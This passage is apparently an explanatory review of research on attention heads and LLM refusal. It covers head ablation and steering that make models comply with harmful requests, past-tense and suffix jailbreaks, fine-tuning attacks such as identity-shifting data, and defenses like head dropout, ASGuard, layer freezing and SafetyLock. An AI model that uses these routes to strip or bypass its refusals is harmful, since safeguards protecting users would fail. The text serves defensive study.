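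The researchers removed attention heads from Llama-2-7b-chat, Llama-3-8B, Qwen-7B and Qwen2-7B and tested the models on 50 plain harmful requests. In all four, removing a moderate number of heads made harmful replies much more common. With 50 heads removed, about 5% of the total, Llama-3 gave fluent instructions in response to a poisoning request it had refused before. Zhou and colleagues got a large effect by disabling only one head, but they flattened its attention rather than removing its output.

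In Llama-2, two heads in layer 12 and two in layer 16 ranked near the top for every prompt. Jailbreaks lowered the combined score of the eight highest-scoring heads, but not evenly. One attack reduced the score of a head in layer 12 to almost zero while raising the score of another in layer 16.

Removing too many heads damages the model's general abilities. With 150 heads removed, Qwen answered 36% of the requests by saying it was not sure what the user meant, and with 200 removed this rose to 46%. A judge that checks only for harmful content would presumably rate these replies harmless, so a low harmfulness rate after heavy removal doesn't always mean that the model still refuses.

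### Training with half the heads missing

The training method is a version of dropout, a common technique that switches off random parts of a network during training so that it can't rely on any one of them. Here the parts are whole attention heads. With a dropout rate $\beta$, each head's output becomes

$$O_h'=\frac{m_h}{1-\beta}\,O_h,$$

where $m_h$ is 0 with probability $\beta$ and 1 otherwise. Dividing by $1-\beta$ keeps the average output the same. Huang and colleagues apply this in every layer, because dropping only the heads they had already identified might fit the method too closely to one model.

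Suppose a layer has four attention heads, and the model refuses when their outputs along the refusal direction total at least 4. In a concentrated version of this model, one head writes 8 and the others write nothing. In a spread version, each head writes 2. Both versions refuse when all the heads are on. Training with a dropout rate of 0.5 turns each head off at random half the time and doubles the outputs of the heads that remain. The concentrated version then fails to refuse half the time, because it loses its only useful head. The spread version fails only when all four heads drop out, or one time in 16, because a single remaining head writes 4. These failures raise the training loss, so training favors the spread version. After training, all the heads stay on and their outputs are no longer doubled. Removing one head can then stop the concentrated version from refusing, while the spread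 version keeps refusing until it loses three.

The preference for spreading also shows up in a simple formula. If head $h$ writes $w_h$ and training penalizes the squared distance from a target $T$, the expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Big(\sum_h \frac{m_h w_h}{1-\beta}-T\Big)^2\right]=\Big(\sum_h w_h-T\Big)^2+\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\sum_h w_h^2.$$

For a fixed total, the last term is smallest when every head contributes equally. In the example, it is 64 for the concentrated version and 16 for the spread one. Language models train on a different loss, but their training similarly discourages relying on one head.

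Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the four models on 256 harmful instructions ($D_H$) and on ordinary instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset ($D_B$). The target replies $y$ came from each model itself before training. The method minimizes

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{D_H}\big[-\log \pi_{\theta,\,\beta=0.5}(y\mid x)\big]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{D_B}\big[-\log \pi_{\theta,\,\beta=0}(y\mid x)\big],$$

where $\pi_{\theta,\beta}$ is the model with weights $\theta$ and dropout rate $\beta$. On harmful instructions, an average of half the heads are missing. On ordinary ones, all of them are present, and the model learns to keep answering as it did before. With $\alpha=0.2$, the ordinary instructions get four times the weight. Lower dropout rates of 0.1 or 0.3 could cause overfitting and a notable loss of ability, which the researchers put down to how concentrated refusal already is in finished models.

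### Results under head removal and jailbreaks

After training, Huang and colleagues recomputed the refusal direction, ranked the heads again, and repeated the removal test on the heads that now scored highest. As they removed heads, harmful replies increased much more gradually than in the first test. They then ran four automated attacks: two versions of AutoDAN, a suffix attack called SI-GCG, and Adaptive, which combines a written template with random search. The table shows the percentage of replies that Llama Guard 3 judged harmful, before and after training.

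| Model | AutoDAN-GA | AutoDAN-HGA | SI-GCG | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 38 → 0.7 | 71 → 0 | 80 → 0 | 100 → 0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 100 → 0 | 100 → 1.3 | 74 → 0 | 100 → 0 |
| Qwen-7B | 100 → 0 | 100 → 2 | 81 → 0 | 100 → 2 |
| Qwen2-7B | 100 → 0.7 | 100 → 21 | 75 → 8 | 100 → 4 |

These are very large improvements for a training set with only 256 harmful instructions. Blanket refusal doesn't explain them, since the models refused about as many harmless requests as before. But Huang and colleagues, who ran the attacks' published code, didn't say whether they optimized the attack prompts against the original models or the retrained ones. Prompts optimized against the original models would be much easier for the retrained models to resist. They also didn't test attacks that rewrite the request, such as PAIR.

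### Whether the spreading causes the improvement

The most important missing comparison is the same fine-tuning with no dropout, because the gains could come from the extra refusal training. This is a serious possibility given the results in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, where Coalson and Hong tested a method that trains models to recover and refuse after the start of a harmful reply but does nothing to make the refusal redundant. It cut average attack success from 14.2% to 2.2% in Llama-2-7B and from 10.9% to 2.2% in Llama-3-8B, though both models also became much more likely to refuse harmless requests. In Gemma-2-9B, it lowered the average only from 47.5% to 39.6%.

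Their own method, which works on refusal directions instead of heads, provides better evidence that redundancy matters. In each round, the researchers find a direction that the model needs in order to refuse, then train the model to refuse with that direction and all earlier ones deleted. After ten rounds on Llama-3-8B, deleting all ten directions raised attack success from 0% to only 1%. In a comparison version, training deleted only the newest direction, so the model could keep relying on the older ones. Deleting its ten directions raised attack success from 0% to 97%. On Gemma-2-2B, about a fifth as many jailbreaks succeeded with the full method as with the comparison version. The two versions differ only in what training deletes, so extra refusal data can't explain the gap.

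Across five models and six attacks, the full method reduced average attack success from 28.4% to 1.6%. A rival method, which trains the model to resist disturbances to its activations without building separate refusal directions, reduced it to 2.1%. The difference between the two methods was not statistically significant. Redundancy seems to help, but other kinds of training can reduce attack success nearly as much.

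*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) uses a method closer to dropout, randomly deleting a single refusal direction during training. Deleting it too rarely gave the model too little practice at refusing without it, while deleting it too often made the model refuse too many harmless requests.

Head dropout also trains against a different kind of failure than jailbreaks cause, because it removes heads independently, while a jailbreak can affect many at once. GCG suffixes did this by drawing attention away from the request. If a hundred heads all depend on attending to the request, such an attack can weaken all of them. In the four-head example, the spread version survives losing two heads but not an attack that cuts every head's output from 2 to 0.9.

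Training dropped heads but left the MLPs running, so the model might also have learned to refuse mainly through its MLPs. This too would produce a flatter curve in the head-removal test. It could still be an improvement, but it would not spread refusal over more heads. The possibility is realistic because Nguyen and colleagues found that MLPs mattered more than heads for refusal in Qwen3-8B after each of the three kinds of training they tried.

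They also found that two models with similarly spread refusal differed greatly in robustness. When Gemma-2-9B was trained with either supervised training or the preference method ORPO, all the heads and MLPs tested contributed roughly equally to refusal. On the WildJailbreak attacks, the supervised model gave harmful answers to 44.2% of prompts, compared with 3.4% for the ORPO model. Spreading refusal evenly is evidently not enough to make a model robust.

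Concentrating refusal in a few heads is not always a handicap. *How to Make LLMs Safer?* describes the opposite remedy, amplifying the heads that detect harm and produce refusals. This raised Llama 3's share of safe replies from 77% to 99% under GCG and from 15% to 99% under another attack, ADV-LLM. Strengthening the existing heads can therefore also stop a suffix attack, at least while those heads are working.

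*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) linked the concentration of refusal in a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model to refusals that all begin alike. Training on refusals with more varied openings may be a simpler way to reduce this concentration. It could spread the resulting changes over more directions and make refusal harder to delete. Huang and colleagues train on the model's own refusals, which tend to share stock openings, so their data may partly counteract the dropout.

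### ASGuard: repairing one known weakness

Many models that refuse to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail will answer if the user asks how people made them in the past. In *ASGuard*, Park, Park and Kang (2025) try to fix this one weakness by looking for heads that help the attack succeed, rather than for safety heads.

They start with 100 harmful requests, rephrase each one 20 times, and separate the requests that succeed only in the past tense from those that the model refuses in both tenses. For a request that succeeds, they run the model on the past-tense version with its harmful answer and on the present-tense version with a refusal. Each connection from a component $u$ to a later component $v$ then gets a score:

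$$\text{score}(u\to v)=(z_u-z_u')\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial(\text{input of }v)}\bigg|_{z'+\frac{k}{m}(z-z')}.$$

The first factor is how much the output of $u$ differs between the two runs. The second is how sensitive the result $\mathcal{L}$ is to the input of $v$, averaged over $m=100$ steps between the runs. A connection scores high if it both changes with the tense and affects the result. Park and colleagues keep the 5,000 strongest connections, repeat the process for requests that the model refuses in both tenses, and select the heads that appear only when the attack succeeds. Yin and colleagues likewise found that a small fraction of heads in reasoning models strongly suppress refusal.

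Setting the selected heads to zero lowers attack success by 4 to 13 percentage points, compared with 1 to 2 points for random heads. ASGuard makes a finer adjustment. It multiplies each entry, or channel, of a selected head's output by its own learned number:

$$H_j'=H_j\odot s_j.$$

If a head's output is (2, −1, 3) and its scaling vector is (1, 0.5, 0), the result is (2, −0.5, 0), which leaves the first channel unchanged and removes the third. In Llama-3.1-8B, the 11 selected heads have 128 channels each, so their scaling vectors contain 1,408 numbers in total. Park and colleagues train these numbers so that the model refuses past-tense requests, while keeping the model's weights fixed.

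ASGuard next freezes the scaling, fine-tunes the model's weights on refusals with the scaling in place, and then removes the scaling. Like head dropout, it trains the model with some heads altered and later undoes the change, but ASGuard alters the same few heads every time.

Park and colleagues argue that the altered state makes the vulnerable route harder to use, so the model learns another way to refuse. The results favor their account, since attack success was lower after full ASGuard training than with scaling alone in all four models. Training could have had the opposite effect, because the scaling already pushes the model toward refusal and so leaves the weights less to learn, and removing the scaling might have brought the weakness back. The last column of the table shows ordinary fine-tuning on a mixture with 30% past-tense refusals.

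| Model | Heads selected | No defense | Heads set to zero | Scaling only | ASGuard | Ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 42% | 29% | 13% | 8% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 | 51% | 41% | 37% | 8% | 0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 9 | 38% | 34% | 26% | 19% | 0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 10 | 28% | 22% | 17% | 9% | 8% |

Ordinary fine-tuning blocked more attacks than ASGuard in every model. The case for ASGuard is that it has fewer side effects, chiefly less refusal of harmless requests. A test in Llama supports this, because choosing the right heads did more to limit side effects than to block attacks. Applying the full procedure to ten random heads cut attack success to 5%, slightly below the 8% for the selected heads, but caused far more over-refusal.

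The numbers for past-tense attacks may also be optimistic, because Park and colleagues use the same collection of 100 requests for training and testing and describe no separate test set.

The rebuilt map of connections in the repaired Llama no longer included 10 of the 11 heads. A probe could still distinguish past from present tense using some of those heads, in one case slightly better than before. Apparently, the model still detects the tense, but the tense no longer leads it to answer.

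### A broad remedy or a targeted one

ASGuard needs a known attack and examples of it succeeding, while head dropout needs neither. But ASGuard's repair for past-tense requests also protected Llama against other attacks. It cut the success rate of GCG from 15% to 1%, and that of LogiBreak, which rewrites requests as formal logic, from 30% to 15%. Park and colleagues also made separate repairs for these two attacks, using four heads for GCG and two for LogiBreak. Only one of these heads was among the 11 used in the past-tense repair, yet the results were similar, with success rates of 1% for GCG and 13% for LogiBreak. If repairing different heads gives nearly the same protection, much of the benefit probably comes from a general increase in refusal.

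Head dropout has the opposite problem, since it updates every head, including many with other functions. *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (2026) traces most of the ability that models lose in safety training to updates of a small group of heads, and largely avoids the loss by not updating those heads. Doing the same during dropout training might work, but it would leave fewer heads to spread refusal across.

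The two remedies could also interfere with each other. Nguyen and colleagues found that steering a single head barely changed attack success in the supervised Gemma model, where refusal was spread out, and they suggest that other components compensated. Park and colleagues acknowledge that ASGuard depends on finding a weakness in a few identifiable places. Spreading refusal across more heads may therefore make a model harder to repair by adjusting heads, even as it makes the model harder to break by disabling them. No one has tried ASGuard on a model trained with head dropout, or applied several ASGuard repairs to the same model.

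Both papers also leave the effects of further fine-tuning untested. Anyone who downloads the model can fine-tune it, and later updates could concentrate refusal in a few heads again or make the model vulnerable to the past-tense attack again, unless something such as freezing the important weights prevents it.

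## The case for protecting safety heads during fine-tuning

People often fine-tune language models on their own data, either through a fine-tuning service or by downloading an open model, and this can weaken refusal even when no one intends it to. One response is to find the parts of the model responsible for refusal and protect them while training the rest on the new task. There is little evidence on protecting attention heads specifically, because most published tests protect whole layers, individual weights or directions in the weights.

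### How further training weakens refusal

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on just 100 harmless examples from Alpaca. Attack success on HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests, rose from 6.2% to 75.4%.

The result depends heavily on the training method. LoRA, a popular one, keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. With LoRA, the same 100 examples left attack success at 2.4%, though 5,000 examples raised it to 44.8%. The full fine-tuning also cut the model's score on a general knowledge test from 68.6% to 55.0%, so it damaged more than refusal.

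The choice of examples also matters. In *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the same model on 1,000 random Alpaca examples, and attack success on HEx-PHI rose only from 5.9% to 9.0%. Training on the 1,000 examples whose internal representations were closest to harmful answers and furthest from refusals raised it to 31.4%, although these examples also came from a harmless dataset.

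Refusal behavior lost during fine-tuning is surprisingly easy to restore. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-2-7b-chat on ten "identity-shifting" examples, which recast the model as an "Absolutely Obedient Agent". Its safety score on plain harmful requests dropped from 100% to 0%. Training on ten refusals then raised the score back to about 99%. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) restored safe behavior in a reasoning model called R1 by removing neurons tied to reasoning, without adding weights.

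Fine-tuning on ten examples is too little to teach a model what is harmful, so most of what the model needs in order to refuse must survive. Protecting the parts responsible for refusal therefore looks feasible, but it may not be enough if the model complies even when they are intact.

### Freezing heads and individual weights

To freeze a weight is to leave it out of training. In each training step, a mask $m$ multiplies the gradient of the loss $\mathcal{L}$:

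$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta\,\big(m\odot\nabla\mathcal{L}(w_t)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $m$ is 0 for frozen weights and 1 for the rest. A head's weights form a block of rows in the query, key and value matrices and a block of columns in the output matrix, so a mask can freeze one head and leave its neighbors free. In many newer models the separation is incomplete. Groups of four heads in Llama-3-8B share their keys and values, so freezing all of one head's weights also partly freezes three others.

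The obvious experiment would freeze a set of safety heads in a chat model, fine-tune everything else, and compare the result with freezing the same number of random heads. No one appears to have published it. The nearest studies use similar techniques for other purposes:

- *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) masks the gradients of selected heads in just this way, but to keep fine-tuning from bringing back a concept that someone has erased from a model.
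- *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) holds safe heads fixed while it retrains suspicious ones to remove a backdoor.
- *Hierarchical Safety Realignment* (2025) finds safety heads with the Ships score of Zhou and colleagues and restores neurons in them, but after pruning, which deletes weights to make a model smaller.

The earliest evidence against freezing comes from a study of individual weights. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, ranked the weights of Llama-2-7b-chat by their importance for safety, froze the top fraction and fine-tuned the rest on Alpaca. The table shows the attack success rate afterward.

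| Weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing weights helped when the model was fine-tuned on ten examples but hardly at all with 50 or more, even when two thirds of the weights were frozen. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the existing safety mechanism.

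One study used probes to look for safety heads. Probes on more than half of the heads distinguished harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy. For the same loss of general ability, removing the best-scoring heads weakened safety less than removing weights that mattered for safety but not for other tasks. A defense that selects heads by probe score could therefore protect the wrong ones.

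### Freezing whole layers

Freezing layers has produced better results. In synthetic experiments, Zheng and colleagues found that the first 150 steps of training on a new task undid much of the model's ability to apply what it knew, and that the layers nearest the input played a large part in this. So they froze those layers and repeated the identity-shifting attack on Llama-2-7b-chat. The jailbreak rate was 99.80% without freezing, 79.61% with the bottom three layers frozen, and 1.15% with the bottom six frozen.

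That is a very large effect from freezing 6 of 32 layers. But those layers contain 192 heads as well as their MLPs, so the test can't show whether the heads were responsible. The attack was also light, with only ten examples.

In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested freezing against heavier attacks. They first fine-tuned six models on harmful questions and answers, which nearly eliminated refusal. Then they copied the original model's complete internal state into the damaged model, one layer at a time, and found the first layer where this brought back at least half of the refusals that copying could restore. They froze every layer up to that point and repeated the attack on the remaining layers.

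Without an attack, the models refused 91–100% of plain harmful requests. After an attack with 100 harmful examples, they refused at most 3% despite the freezing, even in Llama-3.1-8B, where 18 of the 32 layers were frozen. Freezing did better with fewer examples. In Llama, it still worked with ten but had failed by 25, so its success against Zheng and colleagues' ten-example attack is not surprising.

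Counting refusals alone understates the effect of freezing, because many replies across the six models contained a legal or ethical warning instead of a refusal. In OLMo-2-13B, Llama Guard rated 89–95% of replies unsafe after the ordinary attack, but only 23–63% when the lower layers were frozen. The improvement was small in Llama-3.1-8B, from 94–98% to 89–92%.

### Limiting gradients and changing coordinates

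A less rigid approach lets every weight move but blocks movement in certain directions. If the columns of $U$ are perpendicular directions of length one that matter for safety, the projected update is

$$\Delta W'=(I-UU^{T})\,\Delta W.$$

If the update is (3, 4) and the protected direction is (1, 0), the projection leaves (0, 4). The method works only if someone can find the right directions to protect.

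*Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (Kim, Won et al., 2026) argues that freezing individual weights fails because each one holds only part of the information about safety. Suppose refusal depends on the sum of two weights, 3 and 1. If we freeze the first, training can still change the second to −2, which lowers the sum from 4 to 1. If we instead describe the pair by its sum and difference, freezing the sum protects refusal completely while training can still change the difference.

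Their method, WSR-Tune, looks for such coordinates in every layer it covers. It runs harmful prompts with refusals through the model, collects the inputs that reach a weight matrix $W$ as the columns of a matrix $H$, and finds their main directions of variation:

$$HH^{T}=U\Sigma U^{T},\qquad \widetilde W=WU.$$

The matrix $\widetilde W$ holds the same weights in the new coordinates. WSR-Tune then measures how strongly each entry affects the loss on refusals, freezes the 10% with the largest effect and trains the rest. Kim and colleagues applied this to both attention and MLP matrices, so their results are not specific to attention or to individual heads.

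The table compares WSR-Tune with ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights. The training data were harmless math problems. Attack success is judged by keywords and averaged over plain requests and three kinds of jailbreak.

| Model | Attack success, ordinary | Attack success, WSR-Tune | Math accuracy, ordinary | Math accuracy, WSR-Tune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 20.8% | 6.9% | 41.2% | 39.0% |
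| Llama-2-13B | 10.0% | 1.4% | 45.9% | 49.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8.7% | 6.4% | 21.5% | 22.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.3% | 5.6% | 12.1% | 13.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 3.6% | 2.7% | 67.3% | 70.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5.4% | 5.0% | 69.8% | 70.8% |

WSR-Tune lowered attack success in all six models and raised math accuracy in five. The improvement was large only in the two Llama-2 models, partly because the others had less room to improve after ordinary fine-tuning.

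Most of the drop in attack success in Llama-2-7B didn't depend on the new coordinates. When Kim and colleagues used the same importance measure in the original coordinates to choose which weights to freeze, attack success fell from 20.8% to 9.2%. Switching to the new coordinates lowered attack success further, to 6.9%, and math accuracy fell from 40.4% to 39.0%.

Freezing 1% of the entries in the new coordinates worked about as well as freezing 10%, with attack success of 6.8%. The new coordinates may concentrate safety very well, or the change of coordinates may itself provide some of the protection. Common training algorithms such as Adam scale their steps separately for each coordinate, so changing coordinates alters training even when nothing is frozen. Testing the new coordinates without freezing would separate the two explanations, but the main comparison doesn't include that test.

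SN-Tune, a rival method that freezes safety neurons, did worse in every model than ordinary fine-tuning with no protection. In Llama-3.1-8B, attack success was 54.4% with SN-Tune and 9.3% with ordinary fine-tuning. Kim and colleagues chose a separate learning rate for each method, which may explain part of this gap. Even so, freezing the neurons that a method identifies as important is not guaranteed to help.

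### Surgery: penalizing a change in attention

*Surgery* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) works with attention heads directly, but it constrains what they attend to instead of freezing their weights. It uses the attention sink, a token that receives a lot of attention although it may mean little. The sink is usually the first token of the text. A head's attention shares must sum to one, so when no token is relevant to a head, it can put most of its attention on the sink.

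Liu and colleagues define the sink token as the one that receives the most attention from other tokens, summed over all heads. A head's sink value $\alpha_h$ is the average attention share that the other tokens give to it. They compare the sink value on harmful prompts followed by harmful answers ($X_m$) with the value on harmful prompts followed by refusals ($X_r$):

$$d_h=\alpha_h(X_m)-\alpha_h(X_r).$$

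This difference is the head's sink divergence. During fine-tuning, Surgery adds a penalty for every head whose divergence is positive:

$$\min_w\; f(w)+\frac{\lambda}{|\mathcal{H}|}\sum_{h\in\mathcal{H}}\max(d_h,0),$$

where $f(w)$ is the ordinary training loss and $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of all heads. Suppose a head gives the sink 62% of its attention on harmful answers and 58% on refusals. Its divergence is 0.04, and with the default $\lambda$ of 300 and 1,024 heads it adds about 0.012 to the loss. If the two percentages were reversed, it would add nothing.

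In the main test, customers' data consisted of 1,000 examples, 90% of them math problems and 10% harmful. After ordinary fine-tuning, Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers to 27.6% of harmful requests. Surgery reduced this to 8.9%, compared with 14.8% for the best of six rival methods. It also raised math accuracy from 64.7% to 68.5%. Surgery reduced unsafe answers from 27.3% to 8.2% in Gemma-2-9B and from 27.3% to 11.3% in Qwen2.5-14B. Raising the harmful share of the data from 5% to 20% barely changed the result for Llama. Surgery added about three minutes to an eleven-minute training run.

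The explanation for these results is less convincing. Liu and colleagues propose that heads with positive divergence are the ones that learn harmful behavior. Under one existing defense, raising the harmful share of the data from zero to 50% increased the number of such heads from 553 to 580, a small shift for a large change in the data. They also set the outputs of these heads to zero. In one sentence they report that this made the model more harmful, but they state the opposite in the heading above it and in the conclusion they draw from it.

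After training with Surgery, more than 96% of heads shifted toward negative divergence, so the method changes attention patterns across almost the whole model rather than preserving a few safety heads. It may also do more than prevent damage. When the customer's data contained no harmful examples, the unsafe rate was 15.1% with ordinary fine-tuning and 5.5% with Surgery. The penalty requires a fresh batch of harmful answers and refusals at every step, and this extra exposure could itself make the model safer. Training on the same refusals without the attention penalty would help to test this.

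### Restoring refusal afterward

A provider can also let fine-tuning do its damage and repair the model later. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Locking Down the Finetuned LLMs Safety*, do this at the level of heads, and theirs is the most direct evidence that heads are useful for preserving safety through fine-tuning. Their method, SafetyLock, trains a probe on each head of the original model to separate safe from unsafe replies and keeps the best 24 heads in Llama-3-8B. For each of these it computes a safety direction $\theta$, the average difference between the head's output on safe and unsafe replies. It then adds a multiple of that direction to the same head in the fine-tuned model:

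$$o'=o+\alpha\,\sigma\odot\theta.$$

Here $o$ is the head's output, $\sigma$ adjusts for how much the head normally varies in each entry, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The added vector is the same for every prompt, so a provider can build it into the model's bias terms. Because the directions come from the original model, the provider computes them once, in 2 to 10 minutes, and adds them to each customer's model in under 0.01 seconds.

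Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned models on openly harmful data, on the ten identity-shifting examples, and on 50,000 Alpaca examples. They report that SafetyLock cut attack success from 54.24% to 0.03%, while the share of ordinary requests that the model answered fell only from 99.4% to 98.1%. In the head they examined most closely, the activations for safe and unsafe replies stayed almost the same after each kind of fine-tuning. This agrees with the other evidence that the relevant signals survive, so SafetyLock is strengthening those heads' influence toward safe replies to outweigh damage elsewhere, rather than repairing the heads themselves.

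Lee and colleagues tried to remove the damage itself by splitting each fine-tuning update into directions and deleting the two largest. After short fine-tuning of only the attention matrices, this restored refusal to 76–100% in four models. But in Llama-3.1-8B, recovery fell from 99% of the original refusals in the standard case to 74% when the attack also trained the MLPs, and to 35% when training lasted eight passes through the data instead of three. An attacker who spread the update over more directions reduced recovery to zero.

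### Whether there is a separate region to protect

All these methods assume that safety occupies some part of the model that training for other tasks can leave alone. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, using five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They subtracted a base model's weights from those of its safety-trained version and took the largest directions in the difference as the candidate safety region.

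They then fine-tuned the models on a mixture of 80% math problems and 20% harmful examples and removed the part of the update that lay in this region. This reduced both harmfulness and math accuracy. Removing these supposed safety directions hurt math more than removing random directions did, and reduced harmfulness no faster. In another test, they kept only the part of an update inside the region. For updates from math training, this part improved math more than a random part of the same size did. For updates from harmful training, it made the model more harmful. The region therefore seems to contain directions that strongly affect the model's behavior in general.

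This is a serious problem for defenses that project updates away from such a region. It doesn't rule out every kind of protection, because the candidate directions were the largest changes from the base model, which include learning to follow instructions or answer in a certain style. Kim and colleagues choose their coordinates by how the model processes refusals, and they found a better trade-off, but the lost math accuracy in Llama-2-7B shows that the separation is still not clean.

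Protecting attention heads looks less promising than protecting the rest of the model. Wei and colleagues found that the weights most important for safety and those most important for other tasks overlapped more in the attention matrices than in the MLPs, so shielding heads would restrict learning more than shielding MLPs.

Wei and colleagues found a small group of weights, less than 3% of the total, whose removal eliminated most refusals and left general ability largely intact. But freezing far more of the safety-critical weights during fine-tuning failed to preserve refusal. Fine-tuning may therefore stop a model from refusing without changing a component it needs in order to refuse.

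### Why a frozen head can still fail

Freezing a head's weights does not fix its output, which also depends on inputs from earlier layers. Those inputs also affect how the head distributes its attention. Suppose a head measures a harm feature that has a strength of 3 at the request tokens, and gives those tokens 80% of its attention. It writes 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 toward refusal. If fine-tuning changes the earlier layers so that the feature drops to 1 and the attention share to 30%, the head writes only 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 with the same weights.

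Lee and colleagues' experiments show that this is a practical problem. They fine-tuned only the bottom four layers on 100 harmful examples, so every head above the fourth layer kept its original weights. Refusal still fell to between 0% and 32% in all six models, and Llama Guard classified 50–95% of the replies as unsafe.

Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals by changing the layers after the safety head. When the researchers trained only the top four layers, all the heads below them processed the prompt exactly as before, but five of the six models still lost most of their refusals. Llama-3.1-8B gave unsafe answers to 70–75% of the requests. The unsafe rate was at most 28% in OLMo-2, Qwen and Tulu (a retrained Llama), so losing the standard refusal often didn't lead to a harmful answer.

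Freezing can also move the damage to later layers. After an ordinary attack on Llama-3.1-8B, copying the original model's state into the damaged one began to restore refusal at layer 15. With layers 0 to 17 frozen during training, the attack still stopped refusal, but copying began to restore it only at layers 27 and 28.

Fine-tuning on harmless data also seems to do much of its damage in the late layers. Guo and colleagues found that the refusal signal still grew through the layers of a fine-tuned Llama, but a stronger compliance signal overtook it. Refusal also became about 11 times as sensitive to changes in one of the final layer's MLP matrices, while answering science questions became 1.2 times as sensitive. They restored 97% of the refusal signal by copying the final layer's state from the original model, but this is weaker evidence of where the damage occurred. That state almost fully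 determines the next token, so copying it would restore the original behavior wherever the damage was. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) found a similar pattern in guard models, where fine-tuning on harmless data raised attack success from 9.2% to 17.1% and the largest changes were in the deepest third of the layers.

A defense that shields safety heads would therefore have to preserve both the inputs to those heads and the way later layers use their outputs. Freezing enough of the model to do both leaves little of it to train.

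### The cost to learning, and which customers it protects against

Freezing a few dozen heads would probably interfere little with fine-tuning, since nearly all the weights could still learn the new task. Broader protections can limit learning so much that a customer would be unlikely to accept the model. In Kim and colleagues' tests on Llama-2-7B, three rival methods reduced attack success to between 5% and 10%, but math accuracy was only 14.4% to 19.8%, compared with 41.2% after ordinary fine-tuning.

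These losses in accuracy depend on the setup. Lisa, one of the three methods, was 14.4% accurate in that test but 69.5% accurate in Liu and colleagues' tests on Llama-3-8B, where it did better than ordinary fine-tuning. Surgery itself loses most of its usefulness at the wrong learning rate. At a tenth of the default rate, only 1.5% of answers were unsafe, but math accuracy was 19.4%.

Repairs also undo some of the benefit of fine-tuning. In models trained on mixed data, Lee and colleagues removed the fewest directions needed to restore refusal. The repaired models kept 98% of the improvement in predicting the reference answers, but only 28% of the improvement in how closely their own answers matched those references. A test of prediction alone would have missed most of the loss.

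Whether these drawbacks are acceptable depends on the customer. A careless customer uploads harmless data, or data with a few harmful examples that nobody noticed. Freezing layers can help protect against this carelessness. When 5% of the training examples were harmful, Lee and colleagues' Llama with frozen layers still refused 74–92% of harmful requests and learned its task. Such protection matters because, as *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) points out, someone may publish the weakened model or offer it as a service, which lets malicious users exploit it.

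A provider can also filter the fine-tuning data instead of protecting the weights. Li and colleagues removed the examples that their method flagged as risky from a coding dataset. After training, attacks on Llama-3.1 succeeded 10.25% of the time, compared with 14.5% after removing random examples. On a medical dataset, filtering lowered the rate for Llama-3 only from 29.25% to 28.75%.

An attacker can choose the number and share of harmful examples in the fine-tuning data. At a share of 15%, the refusal rate of Lee and colleagues' frozen model fell to 8–14%. Surgery remained effective at 20%, but the attack data in that test were not designed to defeat it. Any such protection also works only if the provider controls the training, because an attacker who has the weights can leave it out.

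## Whether the selected heads are what makes the model refuse

Most of these defenses select a small set of heads and assume the choice matters. A monitor only needs heads whose output reveals harm, but a method that boosts, repairs or shields heads needs ones that help produce the refusal. Researchers test whether heads do this by disabling them and checking whether the model still refuses. Their results differ widely, sometimes for the same model.

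### Results from disabling heads

The largest effect comes from Yin and colleagues. They took the suppressed heads, whose refusal signal drops when a jailbreak succeeds, and pushed their outputs against refusal while the model processed plain harmful requests. At the end of the instruction, each head's output $o$ became

$$o'=o-0.8\,r_v,$$

where $r_v$ is the pattern in that head's output that contributes to the refusal direction. Pushing 8 heads raised attack success in Llama-3-8B from about 0% to 95.0%, and pushing all 21 raised it to 99.5%. Pushing 21 random heads gave 4.0%. In one example, the model still refused to write code for creating TikTok accounts in bulk when four heads were pushed, but wrote it when a fifth was added.

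In Llama-2-7B, attack success was 81.6% with the eight selected heads and 10.2% with random heads. The random result varied widely over ten draws, with a 95% confidence interval of ±11.6 points. In Llama-3-70B, eight heads raised attack success only from about 6% to 7%, and it took about 40 to reach 97%. But Llama-3-70B has 5,120 heads, so 40 is the same share of the total (0.8%) as 8 is in Llama-3-8B. The 70B test used only 50 requests, and Yin and colleagues report no random-head result for it.

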